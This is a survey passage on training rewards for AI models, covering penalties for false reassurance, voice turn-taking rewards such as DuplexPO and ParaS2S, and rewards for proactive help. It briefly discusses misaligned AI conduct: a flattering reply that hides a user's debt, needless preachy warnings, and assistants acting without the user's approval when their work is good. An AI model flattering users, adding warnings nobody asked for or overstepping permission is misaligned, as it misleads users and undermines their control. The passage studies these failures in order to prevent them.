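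The most direct remedy is a **penalty for false reassurance**. The existing bans on opening compliments would miss reply A, because it flatters Anna's plan rather than her question. A useful penalty has to depend on the facts. In a simulated conversation, the developer can write the loan and the workshop's income into the character's background and check whether the reply hides the gap between them. The penalty also has to be narrow, or the policy will add warnings to everything. Meta already tracks preachy replies as a fault in its characters.

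The booking experiments are the closest test of this idea. They show that a reward for real success can restrain a reward for good feelings, but they used simulated customers and goals that a program could check.

If such a penalty works, the emotion score is still useful. Suppose the simulated Anna's final score is 90 after reply A, 60 after a tactful warning and 25 after a blunt one. Reply A wins if the emotion score is the only reward. If a reply that hides the repayments gets no reward, the tactful warning wins instead, and the policy learns to tell Anna the truth as kindly as it can.

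## Social skill in voice conversation

Social skill in voice conversation means choosing when to speak, when to stop and how to sound, as well as what to say. An assistant could word a warning about Anna's loan tactfully and still deliver it badly, by cutting her off or using the cheerful tone of an advertisement.

### What speech adds to text

Turn-taking is how people manage the change from one speaker to the next. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *pause*, which is a silence within one person's turn, from a *gap*, which is a silence between one person's turn and the other's. When a speaker falls silent, the listener can't yet know whether she has stopped to find a word or finished her turn.

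People also speak at the same time. A *backchannel* is a short sign of listening, such as "mm-hm", that doesn't claim the turn. A *barge-in* is an attempt to take the turn while someone else is talking. Only a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time, can say "mm-hm" while Anna talks. *Paralinguistic cues* are features of a voice other than the words, such as pitch, loudness, speed and hesitation. They can suggest that a speaker is upset, joking or very young.

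Gaps between speakers in conversation are usually very short. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds. Planning even one word takes about 600 milliseconds, so people must start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. A program that waits for silence before preparing its answer will usually be late.

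A voice assistant can reply quickly, sound human and give correct answers but still lack social skill. If it replies within 200 milliseconds of every silence, it will interrupt users whenever they stop to think. A voice that sounds perfectly human can be far too cheerful about a funeral. Correct directions to the chapel are little use if the assistant keeps reading them out while the user is asking another question.

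### The same two seconds of silence

Suppose Anna tells a voice assistant that her father died last week. Two seconds of silence before the reply may sound respectful. If she then asks what time the florist closes, the same pause will sound like a dropped connection.

A reward computed from the transcript can't account for silences or tone, because the transcript leaves out both. "I'm fine" reads the same whether the speaker says it brightly or through tears.

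Simple timing statistics, such as average delay, don't measure whether an assistant pauses at the right moments. An assistant that waits two seconds after bad news and 0.2 seconds after a question has the same average delay, 1.1 seconds, as one that does the reverse.

A single statistic can also hide a serious failure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, tested several models on speech with hesitations and false starts. DuplexPO is their own training method, and Moshi is an open full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai:

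| Model | Took its turn | Delay before replying | Replies that interrupted the user | Stopped before the user resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 100% | 0.44 s | 12% | 71.9% |
| Starting model for DuplexPO | 99% | 7.33 s | 8% | 64.8% |
| Model that imitated human conversations | 100% | 14.24 s | 4% | 93.3% |
| DuplexPO | 100% | 0.24 s | 5% | 100% |

The model that imitated human conversations interrupted least, but it waited more than 14 seconds to reply. Moshi replied quickly but interrupted three times as often. DuplexPO seems to have solved both problems, but the interruption rate excludes replies that begin while the user is pausing mid-turn. If Anna stopped to compose herself and the assistant started talking, that wouldn't count as an interruption.

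### ParaS2S and tone of voice

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model responds to how somebody speaks. Its test sentences are neutral in wording, and each is spoken in two contrasting styles. For example, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" should get a different reply depending on whether the speaker sounds happy or angry. Most existing models gave much the same reply to both versions, so they often scored 5 out of 5 for one and 1 for the other.

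The researchers, at ByteDance and National Taiwan University, trained Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, in four steps:

1. **Building a slow judge.** Separate programs transcribe the user's speech and the reply, estimate the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and describe the tone of the reply. A text model reads all this and scores the reply from 1 to 5.
2. **Warming up the policy.** The untrained policy's replies were all similarly tone-deaf, so they earned similar scores and gave training nothing to reinforce. The policy first imitated suitable replies that a language model had written and a speech synthesiser had spoken.
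3. **Distilling the judge.** The policy, whose replies now varied, wrote 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts. The slow judge scored them, and a single, faster model learned to predict its scores.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy produced eight replies per prompt, and the fast model's scores served as rewards.

The slow judge relies on programs that can recognise a style of speech without guessing it from the words. Yang and colleagues trained these on sentences with the same wording in different styles, so that the words alone could not reveal the answer. They then compared several judges with the ratings of three human experts:

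| What the judge receives | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Audio only (OpenAI's gpt-audio) | 0.62 |
| Transcripts and the user's true style | 0.76 |
| Transcripts, the user's true style and the reply's tone | 0.78 |
| Transcripts, the user's estimated style and the reply's tone | 0.72 |

The training scores came from the version with estimated styles, because a developer won't have true labels for ordinary recordings. Describing the reply's tone added surprisingly little to the judge's agreement with people, which came mostly from whether the reply's words suited the user's tone. This reward may therefore do less to improve how the policy itself sounds.

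Ten listeners from outside the project also rated the results. Their average rating rose from 2.70 for the original model to 4.00 after supervised training and 4.30 after reinforcement learning. On recordings of human speakers, reinforcement learning raised the rating from 3.81 to 4.10. But those recordings came from two collections of largely acted dialogue, in which people may express emotions more clearly than they would at home.

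Reinforcement learning also reduced the amount of demonstration data needed. A policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning did better than one trained only to imitate 100 hours. With five hours of demonstrations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement because the policy produced too few good replies for the reward model to learn from.

ParaS2S scores one reply at a time and does not measure when the reply begins, so a gentle reply that interrupted the user would score as well as one that let the user finish.

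### SDiaReward and natural-sounding dialogue

*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores longer stretches of dialogue, using a reward model trained on about 200 hours of paired speech. In most pairs, the better version is a recording of people talking, and the worse one is a synthetic reading of the same words. In the others, both versions are synthetic, but one has the fillers and broken sentences of ordinary speech, while the other sounds like written prose.

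The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the intended version in 96.7% of pairs on the team's own benchmark. GPT-4o Audio recognised the conversational wording 98% of the time, which can be done from a transcript alone. It preferred the human recording to the synthetic one only 51% of the time, and a transcript doesn't help with that comparison.

However, the team labeled the better versions by assuming that human recordings beat synthetic ones and that spoken style beats written style, without asking listeners to choose. When three people rated a random sample of 20 pairs, they agreed with those labels 76.7% of the time. A model that matches the labels far more often than people do has probably learned something about how the team made the pairs, as well as what listeners like.

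The model may be detecting traces of speech synthesis. Lu and colleagues tested this with three synthesisers not used in training, and the model still chose the human recording 91–98% of the time. An ordinary deepfake detector did so only 39% of the time on one of them. This makes it less likely that the model is simply detecting artefacts, but it could still be rewarding speech for seeming human, which is different from being able to tell a tactful machine from a tactless one.

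The scores also depend on the type of recording. The preferred versions of spontaneous conversations typically scored around 0.8, while more than half of the preferred studio recordings scored below zero, so a developer couldn't use the same passing score for every type of recording. Group-relative training would cancel much of this difference, but Lu and colleagues haven't yet used the model to train a voice assistant.

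### One interruption, scored two ways

Chen and colleagues' reward model takes the two sides of a conversation as separate audio tracks. It writes one analysis of whether the assistant's words made sense and another of whether the assistant spoke at the right moments. It then gives a single score of 1 if both were acceptable and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Anna asks how the guests can get to the chapel, and the assistant starts describing the bus route. She breaks in with "No, they're coming by train." The policy produces four versions of what happens next. The table gives each version's group-relative advantage under the two kinds of scoring:

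| Version | Stops promptly | Gives train directions | Advantage from one pass-or-fail score | Timing advantage | Content advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | No, returns to the bus | −0.58 | 1 | −1 |
| C | No, talks over her | Yes | −0.58 | −1 | 1 |
| D | No, talks over her | No, returns to the bus | −0.58 | −1 | −1 |

Version B stopped when it should have, but the single score discourages everything it did, including stopping. The score also discourages version C's correct directions. If the policy had produced only versions B, C and D, every score would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing.

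Over many groups, the single score still correctly favors stopping. The two versions that stopped have an average advantage of 0.58, and the two that did not stop have an average of −0.58. But training the policy on which decisions mattered takes many more examples.

Adding the two scores helps only partly. The totals would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, so versions B and C would both have an advantage of zero, and training would not reinforce anything they did, good or bad. To assign credit properly, the developer has to apply the timing advantage to the moment when the assistant stops or keeps talking, and the content advantage to the words that follow.

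Chen and colleagues chose a single pass-or-fail score because people give such labels more consistently, and because users tend to consider a conversation bad if either part fails. They propose separate scores for the two parts as a next step, but they haven't trained a voice model with either kind of reward.

Their model's accuracy also depends heavily on the test. It judged 98.5% of synthetic dialogues correctly, but only 77.3% of 44 real conversations between people and voice assistants. GPT-4o judged 68.2% of those correctly, only four conversations fewer. On 53 conversations between two people, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 92.5% compared with 86.8%. Most of those conversations went smoothly, so a judge that seldom detects faults would score well on them.

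### Rewards for starting, listening and stopping

DuplexPO trains timing separately and leaves the content mostly alone. Its policy is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model that can already follow spoken instructions. Every 80 milliseconds, it can stay silent, start talking, continue or stop. Training works as follows:

1. The team takes a recorded conversation between two people and gives the policy the part of one of them.
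2. It selects short windows around the moments when that person spoke, from one second before they started to two seconds after they finished.
3. The policy continues the conversation four times from the start of each window.
4. A program compares each continuation with what the person in the recording did.

The reward for **starting** is highest when the policy begins at the same moment as the person. If it begins $\tau$ seconds away from that moment, it earns

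$$R_{\text{start}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 seconds, starting half a second late earns 0.61. The tolerance is smaller for early starts, because interrupting is usually worse than being slightly slow. With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, starting half a second early earns only 0.14.

The reward for a **backchannel** is 1 if the policy speaks when the person in the recording said "mm-hm" or something similar, and it falls the further the policy's timing is from that moment. The reward for **stopping** is 0 if the policy falls silent soon after a barge-in, and it drops towards −1 the longer the policy keeps talking. A fourth part penalises unwanted behaviour, such as missing a turn or making a backchannel too long.

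Under this design, if the person in the recording waited two seconds after bad news and answered a simple question at once, the policy gets the highest reward for doing the same. This approach resembles Gurung and Lapata's use of an author's real next chapter, and it has a similar weakness, since another person might have been just as tactful with different timing.

Li and colleagues tested the method on held-out conversations from Seamless, a collection of recorded conversations between two people:

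| Training method | Average error in starting time | Full turns that stopped on time | Backchannels that stopped on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.22 s | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Imitating human conversations | 1.34 s | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned timing reward | 1.32 s | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| Preference training on the best and worst continuations | 1.00 s | 77.8% | 84.7% |
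| DuplexPO | 1.03 s | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Imitating people made the model's timing worse. The learned reward also did worse than the handwritten rules, perhaps because it came from a model that recognises only broad states such as "idle" and "speaking". For this social skill, a few explicit rules applied at the right moments seem to work better than a learned judge.

DuplexPO also kept the model's other abilities. The model's average score on one test of following spoken instructions rose slightly, from 3.43 to 3.68 out of 5. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn when to speak without getting worse at deciding what to say.

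The remaining error of about a second is five times as long as a typical gap. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the policy. If it interrupted one of them, that person kept talking, whereas Anna might have gone quiet or become annoyed.

Gemini 3.0 Pro compared the models by reading transcripts with timestamps and summary statistics. It chose DuplexPO over the starting model in 69.3% of the decisive comparisons on Seamless, but the statistics covered pauses and overlaps, which are close to what the reward had trained. In a separate check without the statistics, the judge chose the original timing over a version one second early in 21 of 26 conversations, and over a version one second late in 18 of 26. So the judge can use timing to some extent, but no human listeners compared the models, and the paper's claim that users have a better experience remains untested.

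Conversations with users can also supply preferences. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025), from Kyutai, built a large set of preference pairs from raw recordings of spoken conversations and used them to train a full-duplex model. These recordings contain the user reactions that DuplexPO's fixed recordings lack, but a person or a model still has to decide which of two replies was better.

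### Voice products and their training

NVIDIA has released the training recipe for its Nemotron VoiceChat model, which Li and colleagues adapted. Their version began with 530,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, created by splitting ordinary text between two speakers, followed by 70,000 hours of spoken questions and answers. To teach the model to stop when interrupted, they inserted artificial interruptions into some of its longer answers and made it stop about 0.64 seconds later. This is a simple imitation of barge-in, and the starting model's results show that it leaves room for improvement.

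The behaviour of commercial products is easier to compare than their training. On the test with hesitant speech, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime took its turn 96% of the time, after an average of 2.65 seconds. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 was faster, at 1.59 seconds, but took its turn only 78% of the time. xAI's Grok averaged 3.13 seconds and took its turn 94% of the time. These figures can't show what the companies rewarded, and part of the delay may be useful work, because the benchmark also tests tool use.

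Hume AI, which sells reward signals to developers of voice models, argues in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* that telling a model to sound empathetic produces the same generic warmth in every situation. It recommends a reward that scores the audio itself, is based on many people's judgements and is kept separate from the reward for completing the task. If the two rewards were combined, a model could offset the penalty for upsetting a customer by finishing the booking. The argument fits the evidence from ParaS2S and the interruption example, but Hume has a commercial interest in it and the article contains no measurements.

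### Whose timing is right?

A reward based on one group's conversations will teach that group's habits. In the study by Stivers and colleagues, Japanese speakers answered after an average of about 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers after about 470. An assistant with Japanese timing might therefore seem pushy to Danish speakers, and the opposite mismatch might make it seem hesitant. But all ten languages in the study favoured short gaps, so the differences are variations on a shared pattern.

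Japanese listeners tend to give backchannels much more often than English speakers. A policy trained on English phone calls would probably seem inattentive to them, and one trained on Japanese calls might seem impatient to an American. Li and colleagues accept that their reward may miss culture-specific preferences, and they suggest testing in several languages and adapting to individual users. The developer could also use different reference recordings for each language, which would change the target without changing the reward formula.

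People also differ in how long they pause. Someone who stutters or is speaking a second language may pause longer mid-sentence than other people do between turns. An assistant that replies after a fixed length of silence would often interrupt that speaker.

### Synthetic dialogues and judges that miss the tone

Developers like synthetic dialogues because they can control the timing of every pause and interruption and know the right label in advance, but the timing of real speech is less predictable. When Chen and colleagues trained their reward model without real recordings, its accuracy on synthetic dialogues was still 97.5%, but its accuracy on conversations between people and assistants fell from 77.3% to 56.8%. Adding just 389 real recordings to the final stage of training made up that difference.

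A more basic problem is that general-purpose judges often infer how speech sounds from its words. Yang and colleagues found that gpt-audio invented a plausible tone to match what the speaker had said. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an assistant broke in before the user had finished, yet GPT-4o described the exchange as smooth, with no notable interruptions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the transition as natural. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test a judge on recordings where words and tone conflict before using it as a reward.

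### Guessing feelings from a voice

A reward for responding to emotion assumes that the voice reveals it, but a user might sound flat because of grief, tiredness or a cold. Recognising emotion was one of the weaker parts of ParaS2S. When the judge had to estimate the user's style instead of receiving the true label, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for emotion and from 0.78 to 0.70 for sarcasm, but much less for gender. Even the "true" label recorded only the emotion that a synthesiser or an actor was meant to express.

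Guessing a user's emotion wrongly can be worse than not guessing at all. If the assistant tells a user that she sounds angry when she is only tired, it creates a problem that a neutral reply would have avoided. It could instead soften its tone and let her say how she feels. A reward that gives full marks for naming the labelled emotion would discourage that caution.

ParaS2S also rewards the policy for adapting to a speaker's apparent age and gender. Mentioning a parent or guardian makes sense if a child asks how to buy shares. The gender example is harder to defend. A man who asks for gym clothes hears about tank tops and shorts, while a woman hears about sports bras and leggings. A woman with a deep voice would get the wrong list, and many people would prefer the assistant to ask.

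The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, including their voices, at work or in education. A reward that teaches a model to detect a caller's distress could therefore give it an ability that an employer may not lawfully use on its staff.

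## Proactivity, or when to act unasked

Proactivity means choosing to offer, ask or act without a request, when staying silent is a real option. The chatbot was proactive when it warned Anna about her loan, because she hadn't asked for the warning.

Suppose Anna's assistant can read her email and calendar. The florist has confirmed delivery of the funeral flowers for 10, but the chapel doesn't open until 11. The assistant could say nothing, ask Anna whether she wants this fixed, draft a message to the florist, or send one. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), treats these as four options in one decision: silence, asking, assisting and acting.

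Three other qualities are easy to confuse with proactivity:

- **Autonomy** is how much an assistant does without approval. If Anna says "Sort out the flowers and don't ask me about them", the assistant may make twenty decisions alone, but she started the task.
- **Thoroughness** is doing the requested task completely, such as listing every price when she asks for a summary of the florist's email.
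- **Interruption** is breaking into what somebody is doing. An alarm that Anna set herself interrupts her without the assistant deciding anything, while a draft prepared overnight is proactive and interrupts nobody.

Clarifying questions are a borderline case. Tang and colleagues count one as proactive if the assistant could have done something other than ask and the answer changes what it does next. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions about ambiguous requests from its definition.

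### When speaking up is worth it

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the basic reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). A program may misjudge what a person wants, so it should weigh the benefit of helping if its guess is right against the harm if it is wrong. His example was an email assistant that decided whether to do nothing, offer to schedule a meeting or go ahead and schedule it.

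Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, a paper on a proactive assistant of that name, write a similar trade-off as an objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(R_{\text{help}} - \lambda\, C_{\text{intr}})\Big].$$

At each moment $t$, $R_{\text{help}}$ is the value of the help and $C_{\text{intr}}$ is the penalty for intruding with help that is unnecessary, badly timed or irrelevant. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much intrusion counts, and $\gamma$ gives later moments slightly less weight.

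Say that telling Anna about the delivery is worth 10 if she wants the help and costs 4 if she doesn't, perhaps because she has already phoned the florist. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the chance that she wants help is $p$, speaking is worth $10p - 4(1-p)$ on average. That is positive when $p$ is above 4/14, or about 29%. The threshold moves with the circumstances:

| Situation | Value if wanted | Cost if unwanted | Extra cost of any interruption | Speak if $p$ is above |
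|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is free | 10 | 4 | 0 | 29% |
| Anna is free but hates being disturbed ($\lambda = 2$) | 10 | 8 | 0 | 44% |
| Anna is on the phone | 10 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Anna is on the phone and the florist is about to close | 30 | 4 | 3 | 21% |

Clearing the threshold isn't enough to justify speaking now if the assistant can wait. Suppose $p$ is 60% and Anna's call will end in ten minutes. Speaking now is worth 1.4, but speaking after the call is worth 4.4. Tang and colleagues therefore include the chance to speak later in the value of staying silent.

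Asking can also be better than acting on a guess. If the penalty for asking is 1 and a "yes" leads to help worth 10, asking is worth $10p - 1$. When Anna is free, asking beats silence if $p$ is above 10%, and acting beats asking only if $p$ is above 75%. But if the assistant would do the same thing whatever she answered, asking only takes up her time.

Sending a message in Anna's name also requires her permission. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit on what the assistant may do, because a large enough benefit could outweigh a penalty for acting without it. They also warn against inferring permission from behaviour, so her accepting earlier offers wouldn't authorise the assistant to write to the florist.

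### Why this reward is hard to obtain

In practice, nobody knows the 10, the 4 or $p$. The assistant's log records only how people reacted when it spoke, so if it stays silent and the flowers arrive at a locked chapel, the log contains no rejected offer or complaint. Training on those reactions favours speaking when people readily say yes, and can overlook people who needed help but were never offered it.

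A user's acceptance is also weak evidence that the help was useful. Anna might accept a draft message to the florist when she was about to phone anyway, or because accepting was the easiest way to clear the screen. One dataset that Tang and colleagues describe treats the moment someone opened a chatbot as the moment they needed help. This misses needs that people hadn't noticed, and meeting those needs is a large part of the case for proactive help.

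The right amount of initiative also varies between people and from hour to hour. One person wants delivery alerts only after six on weekdays, while another wants to approve any purchase above $50. A personalised reward can capture these differences only after the person has given some feedback, and early mistakes may lead them to switch the feature off.

### What PASK rewards in practice

PASK follows transcripts of meetings, lessons and everyday conversations. For each new piece of text, a 30-billion-parameter model chooses whether to stay silent, explain something quickly or give fuller help that draws on stored information about the user. The model was trained first on 100,000 synthetic examples, then by reinforcement learning on 2,000 real sessions, gathered with the help of 143 users and supplemented from the internet. The people involved, or others familiar with the subject, corrected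 the list of needs in each session.

The training reward has two parts. Rules check the format of the output and whether the model spoke at an appropriate time. A judge then scores the proposed help from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the recorded need, how plausible it is and whether it is necessary. Neither part measures how disruptive an intrusion is, and the reward doesn't include $\lambda$. The balance between helping and intruding depends on the weights given to these scores and on which moments the annotators marked as needing help.

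The team tested the model on 100 other sessions with 3,936 turns, 42% of which warranted help. The trained model handled 83.1% of those turns correctly and 85.2% of the rest, for an average of 84.2%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 80.8%. The untrained model averaged 58.9%, with 28.8% on turns that warranted help and 88.9% on the others. Training mostly taught the model to offer help when it was warranted, but made it slightly worse at holding back when it wasn't. The trained model's lead over Gemini may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of annotation, since the training and test sessions came from the same collection.

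Even at this accuracy, the system would annoy users. With an error rate of 14.8% on turns that need no help, it would make about three unnecessary offers per session, or one roughly every 20 minutes. Ordinary life probably has far fewer moments that call for help. If only 2% of turns called for help and the error rates stayed the same, the system would make about 17 useful offers and 145 useless ones in 1,000 turns.

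The average also fixes the trade-off between missed needs and unnecessary interruptions. A model maximises the average by speaking whenever the chance that the user has a need exceeds the share of turns with one, here 42%, however disruptive an interruption would be.

### ProActor's reward for timing

There is rarely a single right moment to help. Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, therefore reward a range of moments. Their policy, a 14-billion-parameter model, listens to conversations between professionals and clients and proposes software actions, such as looking up an account. Training works as follows:

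1. A language model reads a whole conversation, including what comes later, and marks which actions would have helped at each turn and when each was ready to start. This produces a window of acceptable turns for each action.
2. The policy reads the conversation up to one turn and writes several alternative sets of actions.
3. A program scores each set on *consistency* (whether the actions and their details match the references), *timing* (the share of actions proposed no later than the end of their windows) and *false triggers* (the share of actions marked as ready that fall outside the references).
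4. Group-relative training uses the scores for that turn, so the policy doesn't have to work out which of twenty or more turns earned a reward at the end.

One version of the reward changes its weights during training:

| Stage of training | Consistency | Timing | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.8 (best action only) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle third | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Final third | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

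Suppose two sets of actions both score 0.7 for consistency. The bold set scores 1 for timing, but half of its ready actions are false triggers. The cautious set scores 0.5 for timing and has no false triggers. In the middle third of training, the bold set gets the higher reward, 0.67 against 0.57. In the final third, the cautious set does, with 0.42 against 0.22. The policy can therefore explore acting early before it learns to hold back.

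The team used 7,042 customer-support conversations and 968 mortgage consultations. They report better timing than existing models and similar consistency, and they attribute this balance to rewards that change over time. Rewards from a judge with a proactivity rubric also improved timing but gradually overemphasised it, so a mixed version limits the judge to 30% of the reward.

However, the timing score doesn't penalize acting too early. An action proposed twenty turns early earns as much as one proposed on time, so only the other two scores discourage premature actions. The references also come from a model that has read the end of the conversation. That model may mark an action as useful before the client has said anything to suggest it, which would teach the policy to guess.

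### Learning from 1,000 simulated people

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, simulated a population to make up for the lack of early feedback. They drew 1,000 personas from a pool that matches census data and simulated a week of activities for each, during which an assistant stepped in. They sorted the preferences the personas expressed into five categories: when to intervene, which areas of life matter most, how much control the person keeps, how the assistant should talk, and how it should adapt to different settings.

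Supervised training on data from the whole population first gives the model reasonable default behavior. The model then adapts to one person through *activation steering*, which shifts its internal signals in a chosen direction without changing its weights. Simple feedback determines the shift, and everything runs on the person's own device. In simulation, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

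In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalised assistant's responses more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. But they were responding to scenarios, so the study didn't test how they would react to an assistant that could interrupt their work. The starting habits also reflect a language model's assumptions about how people differ, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

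### Rewarding a question by what follows

A good question often looks unhelpful at first because it doesn't answer anything. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) reward questions by their consequences. They pause a search for information, sample eight possible next questions, and let the model finish the search from each one. The training usually favours questions that lead to all the required evidence sooner. The benchmarks already record which documents each task needs, so this doesn't require a judge.

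The questions in training are search queries, not messages to a person. On the benchmark with the longest chains of reasoning, training raised the share of required evidence the 8-billion-parameter model found from 78.3% to 89.5%, with the same number of questions. The share rose by 7.0 and 5.0 points on two other benchmarks. Learning when to stop was harder. With the number of questions left to the model, training halved it on one benchmark, but the model found slightly less of the evidence, 86.4% instead of 87.6%.

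The team then tested the model, without further training, in a customer-service system with a simulated customer. Being proactive in this setting largely meant asking the customer less. One customer wanted to change the size of some boots in an order but didn't have the order number or remember the email address. The untrained model asked for these details sixteen times, while the trained one looked up the account from the customer's name and postcode, found the order and changed it. Across the retail tasks, training more than doubled the success rate.

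Whether a question is good remains partly a matter of opinion. Two raters agreed 88% of the time on whether a question pursued something the request hadn't stated, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.24).

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, applies a similar idea to conversation. After the policy writes a reply, it continues the conversation with a simulated user in several separate runs. The reward combines how well the task turns out with a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length, averaged over the runs. If Anna asks for "something for the memorial page", a full draft may look like the best first reply, but asking what she wants to say will get a higher reward if the simulated Annas keep requesting rewrites of the draft.

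In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence than a simulated score, but it concerns replies to people who have already asked for help. Neither method tests whether the assistant should have stayed silent.

### How benchmarks score silence and wrong offers

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, test assistants on a simulated phone. A language model plays the user and has to move from screen to screen, while the assistant watches and can read every app. At each turn, the assistant may propose a plan or stay silent, which counts as an empty plan. It can act only after the user accepts. These are some of the results on 143 tasks, using models from 2025:

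| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed | Premature proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 74.7% |

A proposal counts as premature if the user ignores it and looks for more information. For instance, the assistant may offer to schedule a meeting when the user has seen only the first line of the email about it. Gemma made almost as few proposals as Claude, but most of them were premature, so a low proposal rate doesn't prove good judgement.

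Nathani and colleagues suggest using acceptance and task success as training rewards. Staying silent doesn't affect acceptance, because an empty plan is neither accepted nor rejected. A missed chance to help lowers only the success rate. Every task contains something useful to do, so a policy that always stayed silent would mostly fail, and the benchmark can't show how an assistant would behave when nobody needs it.

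Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues, simulates seven to ten days of a person's life in each of ten scenarios. Some opportunities have already passed or resolved themselves, and the assistant should do nothing about them. It earns credit for staying silent only if it has checked the evidence that justifies doing so.

The benchmark also tests whether the assistant postpones work that can wait. In one scenario, the user has 20 minutes for a purchase that closes at noon and a warranty decision that can wait a month. Another score measures whether the assistant goes as far as this user wants, which could mean preparing material, suggesting a step or carrying the step out.

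The team tested 23 combinations of models and agent software, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the work itself, with 65.1 out of 100, but it got the priorities right only 51.7% of the time and matched the user's preferred level of initiative 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on priorities.

Language models also rated how much the user would trust each assistant. Overstepping had little effect on their ratings, which followed the quality of the work much more closely than respect for the user's wishes. But among thirty people who read similar scenarios, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant that had been asking for approval acted without it, even though the action was correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to asking. A policy trained on the models' ratings could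 therefore learn to overstep as long as its work was good.

The same people accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even when it needed correcting. For Anna, an imperfect draft to the florist that is ready in the morning may be better than a perfect one that interrupts her speech-writing.

### The benefit compared with staying silent

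Tang and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what matters most, which is the difference that intervening makes. In outline:

1. Help is valuable only if the person ends up better off than they would have been without it.
2. A recorded need, an accepted offer or a completed task doesn't show what would have happened without the help.
3. Intervening can also damage something that was going well.
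4. So the reward should be the benefit of intervening compared with silence, minus the added costs.

The third step explains how an assistant can predict failure well and still do more harm than good. Suppose 30 of 100 people are about to fail at a task. The assistant offers help to 27 of them and to 20 of the 70 who would have succeeded. If its help lets nine of the 27 succeed but causes ten of the 20 to fail, the number who succeed falls from 70 to 69, even though the assistant spotted 90% of the people about to fail.

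The practical difficulty is that Anna either gets the offer or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. A simulator can run both, as Levy and colleagues do with alternative questions. Adding silence to the alternatives would let group-relative training compare speaking with staying silent. But this would measure the benefit to a simulated person, and real people may respond quite differently.

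The existing evidence does little to close that gap. Of the 13 representative datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare, four use fixed, constructed cases and four replay recordings, where nothing the assistant does can change what happens next. Three more use simulations. One tested 12 people for about an hour, and one followed 1,508 students for a semester but kept their sessions anonymous, so it couldn't trace the effect on any individual. None measured long-term benefit against a comparison group. Nobody yet has a reliable causal measure to train on, although this doesn't refute the argument for using one.

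A field trial would have to randomise the decision to speak. A *micro-randomised trial*, which Tang and colleagues recommend, does this many times with each person. Whenever the assistant has an offer ready and permission to make it, the trial randomly assigns it to speak or stay silent. The trial measures the same outcomes in both cases, such as whether the flowers reached an open chapel and how long Anna took to return to her work. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55% would take about 3,100 such moments, and more in practice because outcomes from the same person tend to be similar.

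During the trial, the assistant should also sometimes speak when it would normally stay silent, because otherwise researchers can't learn when speaking would have helped. It has to record the probability of each choice. If it spoke half the time in some situation, researchers can estimate the results of always speaking there by giving double weight to the outcomes from when it spoke. If it never spoke there, they have no such outcomes to reweight.

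Randomising individual moments can't measure slow effects, because an unwelcome offer on Monday may make Anna ignore a useful one on Thursday. Part of the trial must therefore assign each person to a more or less proactive assistant for months. Other comparisons could randomise whether the assistant asks, drafts or acts, and whether it does so immediately or overnight. Some moments should be excluded from the trial. For example, if the assistant notices that Anna is about to pay a fraudulent invoice, it should always warn her.
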